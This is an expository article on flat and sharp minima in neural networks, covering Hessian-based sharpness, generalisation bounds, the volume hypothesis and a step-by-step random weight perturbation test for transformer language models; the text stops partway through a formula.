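# Flat and sharp minima in transformer language models: what random weight perturbation shows about generalisation

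## Loss surfaces, minima and what generalisation means

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's parameters at which the network makes few errors on its training data, and still makes few if the parameters shift slightly. At a sharp minimum the network makes equally few errors, but a small shift causes many more. Researchers have argued since the 1990s that networks at flat minima do better on data they were not trained on. This idea suggests a test that takes little compute, in which one adds random noise to a trained model's weights and measures how much worse it performs. Researchers now often run this test on transformer language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. Interpreting the results requires some care about what "minimum", "flat" and "generalise" mean.

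### A surface with one parameter

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters, most of which are weights, which multiply the signals passing through the network. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. With the data fixed, the loss depends only on the parameters, so one can picture it as the height of a landscape, called the loss surface, in which each point is one setting of all the parameters. The gradient is the list of the surface's slopes at a point, one per parameter, and training repeatedly moves each parameter a little against its slope. At a minimum, every slope is zero and no small step lowers the loss.

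Take a network with one parameter $w$ and two possible loss surfaces:

$$L_{\text{flat}}(w) = 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2, \qquad L_{\text{sharp}}(w) = 0.1 + 50(w-2)^2$$

Both parabolas have their minimum at $w = 2$, where the loss is 0.1 and the gradient is zero. They differ in their second derivative, which is 1 for the first and 100 for the second. Moving $w$ to 2.1 raises the first loss to 0.105 and the second to 0.6. If the shift is drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average rise is half the second derivative times $\sigma^2$.

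A model with many parameters has a second derivative for every pair of them, and the Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of these derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. As with one parameter, adding Gaussian noise with the same small standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight near a minimum raises the loss on average by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. A perturbation of length $\rho$ in the worst direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.

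Sharpness is the general name for any measure of how fast the loss rises around a minimum, and these two formulas correspond to its two main families. Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, write the perturbed losses behind them as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,L(w+\epsilon) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

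Average-case sharpness is the first of these losses minus the unperturbed loss $L(w)$, and worst-case sharpness is the second minus $L(w)$. The two can differ greatly. On an image classifier, Li and colleagues found that random perturbations had to be roughly a hundred times as long as worst-case ones to raise the training loss by a similar amount. If the surface were a perfect quadratic bowl, the steepest curvature would therefore be about ten thousand times the average.

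The term "minimum" applies only loosely to language models. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* that developers usually stop training long before convergence, because the same amount of compute produces a better model when it is used to train more parameters on fewer tokens. A finished language model is therefore in a low region of its loss surface that still has some slope, so a small step in the right direction would lower the loss further.

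### The weights of a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores its weights in four main kinds of tensor, or rectangular array of numbers. The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses that row as the token's initial vector. A second table, or in some models the same one, turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

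A stack of layers lies between the two, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. In attention, the query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. The feed-forward matrices then process each token's vector separately, usually by expanding it to several times its original number of coordinates and narrowing it again. Normalisation steps keep the vectors at a standard size and multiply each coordinate by a learned number called the gain.

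These tensors differ greatly in how many weights they hold and in how large those weights are. In a model whose vectors have 768 coordinates and whose vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the embedding table holds 38.4 million weights, a query matrix about 590,000 and a set of gains 768. Gains commonly start training at 1 and matrix weights as random numbers of a few hundredths, so noise that is small compared with a gain can be larger than the weights in a matrix.

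### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

Language models train on cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over positions. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A loss of 3 (in natural logarithms) is a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each position. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right.

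Noise can raise a model's loss without changing its accuracy. If noise lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that answer rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but accuracy stays the same because the correct answer is still the most probable one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) saw this contrast in practice in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. Performance stayed level over a range of noise and then collapsed when they scored each generated answer as right or wrong, but the surface was smooth when they used the models' probabilities. They doubt that the threshold between right and wrong fully explains this, because inside the level region the models often worded their answers differently and still reached the correct result.

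### Three things that "robust" can mean

Suppose a model keeps its accuracy under noise and someone calls it robust. The word could refer to any of three properties.

One meaning of generalisation is a small generalisation gap. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) give the standard definition in *Rényi Sharpness*. The gap is the population loss minus the empirical loss, where the population loss is the expected loss over the distribution that the training examples came from, and the empirical loss is the average loss over the training set. Researchers can't compute the population loss, so they estimate it on a test set kept out of training. A model with a small gap can still be bad. For example, a model that guesses at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero. The gap also has less opportunity to grow in language models. Vision models typically see the same images many times,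 whereas a language model often sees each passage only once in its main training run, so its loss on a fresh passage is already a loss on new data.

Another property is good performance on a different kind of data, such as legal contracts for a model trained on encyclopaedia articles. Because the distribution has changed, a model with no generalisation gap may still fail. Papers tend to blur this with the first property. Li and colleagues, for instance, motivate flat minima by possible shifts in distribution between training and test data, but their formal set-up contains a single distribution, so the training and test sets can differ only in which examples were sampled.

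The remaining property, tolerance of changes to the weights, involves no new data. A finished model's weights change when someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on a narrower task), rounds them to save memory, or adds noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues measured this tolerance in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. They added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 to the weights and tested the model's safety behaviour on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. From a sample of random directions they concluded, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of all directions left the score fully intact. But along the worst direction they could find, a very short move destroyed every capability they tested.

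A perturbation test directly measures only how well a model tolerates changes to its weights. Linking that tolerance to the generalisation gap, or to performance on a different kind of data, requires either a theoretical argument or measurements across many models showing that the quantities are correlated.

### Flat minima in the 1990s

The claim that flat minima generalise better is older than deep learning. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed a training method that searches for them. Their longer journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where ...". They wanted such a region because its weights need only a few digits of precision, so the network takes few bits to describe. Networks that are simple in this sense should overfit less.

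The method draws a box around the current weights, with one edge per weight, and makes it as large as possible while keeping the training error tolerable everywhere inside. If $\Delta w_{ij}$ is half the length of the edge for weight $w_{ij}$, then $-\sum \log \Delta w_{ij}$ is, up to a constant, the number of bits needed to describe the weights. Training minimises the ordinary error plus a multiple of this sum, so it trades a little accuracy on the training set for a larger box.

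In one experiment, networks learned to classify points by which side of a line they lay on, using 200 noisy examples, some with wrong labels. The lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten networks in the usual way and ten with the new method, which favours flat minima, from the same starting weights. On 120,000 test points, the error rates of the ordinary networks were between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above the minimum possible, compared with 0.00 to 0.25 for those trained with the new method. When used to predict the German stock index, the method beat its best competitor by up to 63%, with training sets of between 24 and 320 examples.

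These tasks are tiny, and the method changed more than flatness. In the first experiment it switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the improvement might have come from the smaller network. This didn't matter to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who counted both small networks and flat minima as simple. It does matter when comparing networks of the same size, as nearly all later work does.

### Large batches and sharp minima

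An experiment on batch size revived interest in the subject. Calculating the gradient over a whole training set takes a lot of computation, so training normally estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. Larger batches give a more accurate estimate and are easier to spread over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them did worse on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues investigated why in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016; conference version 2017).

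They trained six networks on images of digits (MNIST), photographs of objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and speech (TIMIT). They trained each network from five random starting points, both with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. They measured worst-case sharpness by searching a small box around the solution for the highest training loss they could find, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. Each weight $x_i$ could move by at most $0.001 \times (|x_i| + 1)$.

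| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
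| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had learned their training data about as well as the small-batch ones. In all six pairs the sharper solution did worse on the test set, but a larger difference in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST the large-batch solution was about 170 times as sharp, and its test accuracy was a fifth of a percentage point lower. On the shallow CIFAR-100 network it was about nine times as sharp, and its test accuracy was three points lower. The paper calls this drop in test accuracy from small to large batches the "generalization gap", which is different from the gap between training and new data defined above.

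Keskar and colleagues attributed the pattern to noise in small-batch gradients, which pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not wide ones. In support, they trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs (passes over the training data), saved a copy after each epoch, and continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from early in training ended up sharp and inaccurate, while later copies ended up flatter and accurate, apparently because the small batches had already found a wide valley. They also sampled the loss around the large-batch solutions and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space, and was fairly level in most other directions.

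One of Keskar and colleagues' side experiments fits the explanation less well. When they added rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the images to the training set, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. Large batches no longer did worse, but the sharpness of the large-batch solution was still 469, about half its earlier value and more than fifty times that of the original small-batch solution. They distinguish robustness to the data from robustness to the solution, and the extra images seem to have provided the first but little of the second.

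Others soon questioned the role of batch size itself. For a fixed number of passes over the data, a larger batch means fewer updates of the weights. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) raised the learning rate (the size of each step) for large batches, changed how the network normalised its signals, and lengthened training until the number of updates matched. This removed the large-batch deficit in test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that long stretches at a high learning rate improved the final network even while training and validation errors did not visibly change. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that, with a suitable learning-rate schedule, batches of up to 8,192 images did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection. These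 results do not refute the link between flatness and generalisation. Hoffer and colleagues assumed that link, and argued that wide minima lie far from the starting point and take many updates to reach.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, reproduced the batch-size effect on MNIST, where smaller batches led to wider minima and better test accuracy. They then compared networks trained on all 60,000 images with networks trained on only 60. The networks trained on all the images scored 97.7% on the test set, and those trained on 60 scored 67.5%. But on the loss surface of those 60 images, the less accurate networks sat in wider minima and withstood larger random perturbations. So whether the flatter of two networks is the better one depends on what made them different, such as batch size or the amount of training data.

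Marek and colleagues trained a 30-million-parameter transformer language model on 600 million tokens with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, and every training algorithm they tried reached its lowest validation loss at the smallest batch size. They hypothesise that a language model in training is still far from any minimum, where many noisy steps that each take little compute make faster progress than a few accurate ones. The result resembles Keskar's finding, but their explanation does not rely on flatness.

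## Why a wider minimum might generalise better

Keskar and colleagues found that flat minima and good test accuracy occur together, but their experiments don't explain why. Researchers have offered four arguments. First, the loss on new data may be a shifted copy of the training loss, and the shift would raise the loss less at a flat minimum. Second, a flat minimum takes fewer bits to store. Third, PAC-Bayes theorems bound the error of networks that tolerate noise in their weights. Fourth, wide minima fill more of parameter space, so training may be more likely to find them.

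### A displaced copy of the training loss

Keskar and colleagues sketched the training loss and the loss on new data as two curves of the same shape, one shifted slightly sideways. Training finds the minimum of the training curve. If the other curve has curvature $h$ and its minimum lies a distance $\Delta$ away, the loss on new data at the trained weights is $\tfrac{1}{2}h\Delta^2$ above its minimum. The same shift therefore raises the loss on new data more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

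He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, turned the sketch into a testable assumption. They assumed that, near the minimum, the training and test loss surfaces match once one is shifted by some vector, whose component along each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. They trained ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and computed both losses along a line through the trained weights. The curves differed by up to 0.223, but by at most 0.0335 after a shift of 0.4 along the line. Other lines, networks and datasets gave similar results. However, He and colleagues had first removed the difference in height between the lowest points of the two surfaces. That difference is also part of the generalisation gap, and the displacement argument gives no reason to expect flatness to reduce it.

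Along the lines they used, the loss rose steeply on one side of the minimum and gently on the other. They found such lines in every network they trained. They proved that, under their assumptions, a point somewhat towards the gentle side has a lower expected loss on new data than the exact minimum. Generalisation can therefore depend on a network's position within a valley as well as on the valley's width.

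One reason to expect new data to shift the loss surface rather than change its shape is that some changes in a layer's input have the same effect as changes in its weights. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, replacing $x$ with $x + Ax$ gives the same output as replacing $W$ with $W + WA$. *FAM* (2023) builds on an analysis by Petzka and colleagues that splits the generalisation gap into two parts. Feature robustness is how well the network tolerates small changes in the features it computes, and representativeness is how well the training set represents the distribution it came from. Flatness is related to feature robustness, so the argument for wide minima works only if the training set is representative.

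A more serious difficulty is that the size of the displacement depends on the curvature. Suppose one estimates the mean of a Gaussian with known variance $v$ from $N$ samples, using the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The curvature is $1/v$, so a large variance gives a flat surface. But with a large variance the sample mean also misses the true mean by more, and its squared error averages $v/N$. The expected cost on new data is

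$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{v} \times \tfrac{v}{N} = \tfrac{1}{2N},$$

and $v$ cancels. The flatter surface moves just far enough to lose its advantage.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, argue that curvature alone can't predict the gap, because it leaves out how much the training sample differs from the true distribution. They recommend an old formula that includes both, the Takeuchi information criterion:

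$$\text{gap} \approx \tfrac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C).$$

Here $C$ describes how much the gradient varies between examples. The formula uses the inverse of the Hessian $H$, so if $C$ stays the same, a flatter minimum has a *larger* expected gap. If the model's probabilities match the true ones, $C$ equals $H$, and the expected gap is the number of parameters divided by $N$, whatever the curvature.

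The formula assumes some curvature in every direction, but a trained network has almost none in most of them. Thomas and colleagues therefore ignored the smallest eigenvalues. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) instead used a soft rank of the Hessian, which roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature. They proved that this measure gives the expected gap for large training sets under two conditions. The model must be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and its errors and confidence must be unrelated to the derivatives of its output. The result supports part of the flat-minimum argument, since a network gains from having many nearly flat directions. However, the steepness of the remaining directions matters much less than the trace would suggest.

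### Fewer bits per weight

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber sought flat minima because the weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits. Suppose every weight in a network lies between −1 and 1. If each can be off by up to 0.01 in either direction without harm, 100 possible values are enough, which takes about 6.6 bits per weight. If each can be off by up to 0.1, ten values are enough, which takes about 3.3 bits. A network with a million weights would then need about 3.3 million bits instead of 6.6 million.

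A short description helps because there are few of them. With $k$ bits one can describe at most $2^k$ networks, and the fewer candidates there are, the less likely it is that one fits the training data by luck. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ training examples, a standard bound holds for all $2^k$ networks at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

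With ten million examples, the sharper network's gap is at most 0.48 and the flatter one's at most 0.34. With one million examples, both limits exceed 1, so they rule nothing out.

The bound requires a code chosen before anyone sees the data, and it applies to the rounded network. Rounding all the weights at once must also leave the loss low. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) recounts that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that, for a short description, the minimum should be equally flat for each parameter, not just flat in general. The number of digits also depends on the scale of the weights, since rescaling a network's layers can change the precision its weights need without changing its outputs.

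Researchers have applied the idea to large language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes a bound that holds for versions of LLaMA 2, a family of open-weight models, with two bits per weight, but may not hold for the originals. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived a bound from three quantities: the number of parameters per training token, the variance of the loss, and the error from rounding the weights to a fixed number of bits. When developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, parameters per token stay constant as models grow, while the other two quantities fall. According to this bound, larger models therefore have smaller generalisation gaps, partly because rounding adds less error.

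Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, questioned whether curvature is the right way to count the bits. In their coding scheme, a network's description length is $\log(V_{\text{all}}/V(\varepsilon))$, where $V_{\text{all}}$ is the volume of the whole parameter space and $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of settings whose predictions are within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the network's. As the tolerance shrinks, this volume falls roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, and for $n$ examples the description length grows as $\lambda \log n$. In a quadratic bowl with $d$ directions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$ at any curvature, because a steeper bowl changes only the constant multiplying $\varepsilon^\lambda$. In a valley where some directions never raise the loss, $\lambda$ is smaller. The number of flat directions again matters more than the curvature of the others. Urdshals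 and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a larger $\lambda$ could be compressed less, and when the compression consisted of rounding the weights, the relationship was linear over much of training.

### Noise and the trace of the Hessian

The average rise in loss under noise depends on the trace of the Hessian, and a short calculation shows why. Let $\epsilon$ be a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For small noise,

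$$L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \sum_i g_i\epsilon_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\epsilon_i\epsilon_j,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope along weight $i$. Now average over the noise. Each $\epsilon_i$ averages zero, so the slopes drop out. The product $\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$ also averages zero unless $i = j$, when it averages $\sigma^2$. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

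The slopes cancel, so the formula holds even for a language model that stopped training before reaching a minimum. If the noise on each weight has its own standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the rise becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 H_{ii}$, so the choice of noise determines how much each weight's curvature contributes.

The approximation fails when the curvature changes over the distance the noise moves the weights, and this distance can be long. Noise of 0.01 on each of a million weights moves the weight vector by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$.

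### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory uses the same average. It replaces the single trained network with a distribution of networks, such as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. This distribution, $Q$, is the posterior. Before seeing any data, one must also fix another distribution over weights, the prior $P$. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) gives a common version of the theorem, which goes back to David McAllester. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

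$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,L_{\text{new}}(w) \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,L_{\text{train}}(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If both are Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on the trained weights $w$ and on $w_0$, then, as Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) note in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*,

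$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Common choices for $w_0$ are zero and the random weights from which training started.

Suppose the trained weights lie at a distance of 10 from $w_0$, and $\sigma$ is 0.01. The KL divergence is $100/0.0002 = 500{,}000$. With a million training examples, the logarithm is only about 11 at 95% confidence, so the square root is $\sqrt{500{,}000/2{,}000{,}000} = 0.5$. The noisy networks' average error on new data is therefore at most 50 percentage points above their average error on the training data. If the network tolerates only half as much noise, with $\sigma$ at 0.005, the KL divergence is two million and the bound is about 1, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 1.

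A larger $\sigma$ thus shrinks the square root, but it also raises the noisy networks' training loss, by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Flatness makes this trade-off less costly. In the example, if the unperturbed training loss is zero, the whole bound is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H) + 0.005/\sigma$. For a trace of 100 the best $\sigma$ is about 0.037, and the bound is 0.20. For a trace of 10,000 the best $\sigma$ is about 0.008, and the bound is 0.94. (Trying several values of $\sigma$ adds a small extra term.)

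A tighter version of the theorem gives somewhat better bounds. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) derives the square-root form from this version, which compares the two error rates by their relative entropy. If the noisy networks make no training errors, the tighter version limits their error on new data to 39% for $\sigma = 0.01$ and 86% for $\sigma = 0.005$, instead of 50% and 100%.

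PAC-Bayes bounds don't show that flatness alone is enough for good generalisation. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues (2017) stress that the bound depends on both the expected sharpness and the distance from the prior. Doubling that distance increases the square-root term as much as halving $\sigma$ does. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves, for the networks it studies, that any bound covering every minimum with a Hessian trace below a given threshold becomes vacuous once the threshold is large enough.

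The theorem also applies to networks with noise added to their weights, while people use the unperturbed network. To bridge this gap, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, assumed that noise doesn't lower the loss on new data, which they expect of a fully trained network but not of arbitrary weights. A bound is only an upper limit, so a network may generalise well even if its bound is too loose to be informative. For years, all the bounds for deep networks were this loose. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained useful bounds for small networks trained on MNIST by searching directly for the posterior that made the bound smallest.

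### Wide minima fill more of the space

If one minimum is twice as wide as another along each of $N$ weights, it has $2^N$ times the volume. For 1,000 weights, that is a factor of about $10^{301}$. According to the volume hypothesis, training tends to end in regions that fill a lot of space, so it should nearly always end in a wide minimum. This would explain why training finds flat minima, but we would still need another argument for why they generalise.

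Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, use a version that covers both steps. They ask whether weight settings that generalise well fill most of the volume of all settings that fit the training data. One can test this without gradient descent by drawing weights at random until a network fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, cite experiments on very simple tasks in which this method generalised about as well as gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues cite other experiments, with at most 32 training examples, in which it generalised worse.

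Guessing weights at random takes too long on larger training sets, so Pakman and colleagues used a method from physics. For networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, they used a random walk to estimate how many weight settings fit every training image at each level of test accuracy. Guessing until the weights fit every training image would almost certainly give the most common test accuracy among these settings. The table compares that accuracy with gradient descent's for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights.

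| Data and number of training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the training set grew, gradient descent's advantage shrank in this network and in most of the others tested. Volume apparently explains more of the result when there is more data, although gradient descent was still 9 to 13.5 points ahead at 600 images. Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation, because whether a region generalises well depends on the new data, which the training set doesn't determine. They prefer to say that these architectures have many more weight settings that produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that large volumes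 are a consequence.

### How minima shrink as data grows

Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on 60 images sat in wider minima than far more accurate networks trained on 60,000, and they measured the volumes of the minima to find out why. They moved from each trained network in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, until the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. If $r$ is the distance travelled and $n$ the number of parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$. Because $n$ is so large, the longest of the 500 distances largely determines the result. The method also misses any part of the minimum that a straight line from the trained network can't reach.

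On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training on a given dataset found a minimum that was wider on that dataset's loss surface than the minima found with more data, which fits the volume hypothesis. When Fan and colleagues added data, the old minimum shrank quickly or rose above the threshold, and one that had been relatively narrow became the widest remaining. The longest distance followed a power law in the number of training examples, with an exponent of −0.18 for a simple network on MNIST and −0.34 for one on CIFAR-10. A thousand times as much data therefore reduced the distance to about 28% of its original length on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. The volumes shrank far more, because volume depends on the $n$th power of distance.

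A network trained on all of MNIST also fits any 60 of its images, so its minimum exists on the 60-image loss surface too. But it occupies so little of that surface that training on 60 images has almost no chance of finding it. Looking for narrow minima wouldn't help, because most of them generalise badly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set, the resulting minima were also narrow and generalised very poorly. Adding wrongly labelled images shrank the minimum faster than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. In these experiments, it took more correctly labelled data to reach the narrow minima that generalise well.

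The pattern has exceptions. On two smaller problems, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97, training on the larger datasets sometimes found narrower minima than training on still more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima could together fill more space than one large one. In the arithmetic task they also saw grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the training loss has levelled off. The minimum's volume fell steadily throughout, so the network ended up both sharper and more accurate. Earlier research found that networks which grok this task learn a simple algorithm based on its cyclic structure. A network can therefore have the simplicity that the description-length argument relies on without being flat. Fan and colleagues don't know whether language models follow the same pattern.

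### Flat solutions built by hand

Computing a PAC-Bayes bound normally requires the trained weights. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) avoided this by constructing a flat solution by hand. They studied functions of a string of $T$ bits, all of which can be written as weighted sums of parity checks. A parity check equals 1 if the number of ones among certain bits is even and 0 otherwise. Its degree, $D$, is the number of bits it checks, and the sparsity, $\omega$, is the number of checks in the sum.

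Lintilhac and Shaikh's hand-built transformer computes the function in three steps. An attention layer averages the bits that belong to each check. A feed-forward block turns each average into 1 or 0, depending on whether the number of ones is even. A second attention layer adds up the results with the right weights. Lintilhac and Shaikh proved that the trace of the Hessian at this solution grows no faster than $\omega D^3$, and they bounded the size of the weights in a similar way. They then assumed that training finds a solution, possibly a very different one, that fits the data and whose weights and noise-averaged trace are no larger than those of the hand-built solution. Under this assumption, the PAC-Bayes bound for the hand-built solution also applies to the trained one.

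The assumption held in their tests, where small transformers trained on the same functions had traces and weight norms about a hundredth of those in the hand-built ones. The measured generalisation gap also grew faster than linearly with the degree, as the bound predicts. For ten checks of two bits each on 20-bit strings, the bound was useful with 8,192 training examples, but this version relies on measurements of how noise changes the curvature. The purely mathematical version needs about two billion examples, though only about a million 20-bit strings exist.

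The bound also suggests why transformers do better when they write out intermediate steps. Finding the parity of $T$ bits in one pass takes a single check of degree $T$. If the transformer writes down a running parity after each bit, every step combines only two bits and has degree 2. Lintilhac and Shaikh's bound on the error grows exponentially with $T$ for the single pass, but only linearly when the transformer writes out the steps.

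### Functions that take up no volume

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how much of a transformer's parameter space computes a given function of a bit string, rather than the volume of a particular minimum. They proved that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has many strings at every sufficiently long input length for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. PARITY, which reports whether the number of ones is even, has no such strings because every flip changes the output. FIRST, which copies the first bit, has none because flipping that bit changes the output. The parameter settings that compute either function at every input length therefore have zero volume. MAJORITY, which reports whether most bits are ones, has exponentially many such strings, and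 Kövér and colleagues conjecture that its volume is positive.

The set of weights with which a transformer computes PARITY correctly at every length has zero volume. If we add Gaussian noise of any size to such weights, then with probability 1 the resulting transformer fails on all sufficiently long inputs. So a transformer can generalise perfectly even though no amount of noise is small enough for it to tolerate at every length. The hand-built solutions are consistent with this, because for the parity of all $T$ bits the limit on their trace grows as $T^3$.

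The contrast between PARITY and MAJORITY in Kövér and colleagues' result appears only when the normalisation step divides by the spread of a vector's coordinates with nothing added. Practical models add a small positive constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, every function whose output ever changes, including MAJORITY, fails on long enough inputs. The theorem does not specify the length at which failure must begin. In Kövér and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned FIRST and MAJORITY reliably at moderate lengths but failed to learn PARITY.

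## How the random perturbation test is run

The perturbation test needs no gradients or second derivatives, so anyone who can run a model can test it. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) used random noise to measure the flatness of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because they considered estimates of the Hessian's trace unstable and thought they required far too much computation at that size. Averaging the rise in loss over several draws of noise took them about a minute per fine-tuning dataset.

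### The procedure

The version explained here uses mean-scaled noise, whose size in each tensor follows the average size of that tensor's weights. The tester picks a fixed benchmark, such as 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and several noise levels $s$, such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The steps are:

1. Save a copy of the trained weights and score the unperturbed model on the benchmark.
2. For each tensor, compute the mean absolute weight, $m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |w_i|$, where $n$ is the number of weights in the tensor.
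3. Choose a value of $s$ and replace every weight $w_i$ with $w_i + s\,m\,z_i$, where each $z_i$ is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Score the noisy model on the same benchmark.
5. Restore the weights from the saved copy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with several draws of noise at each value of $s$.
7. Average the scores at each $s$ and plot accuracy against $s$.

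With five noise levels and three draws at each, the model takes the benchmark 16 times, including once without noise.

If the tester skips step 5, the noise accumulates, and after four draws at the same level it is twice as large as intended. Subtracting the noise doesn't restore the weights exactly, because of rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Rounding also removes most noise much smaller than that gap, so tests at very low noise levels need a more precise format.

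The procedure connects directly to curvature. By the formula for noise with a different standard deviation on each weight, the average rise in loss for small $s$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2 \sum_t m_t^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_t),$$

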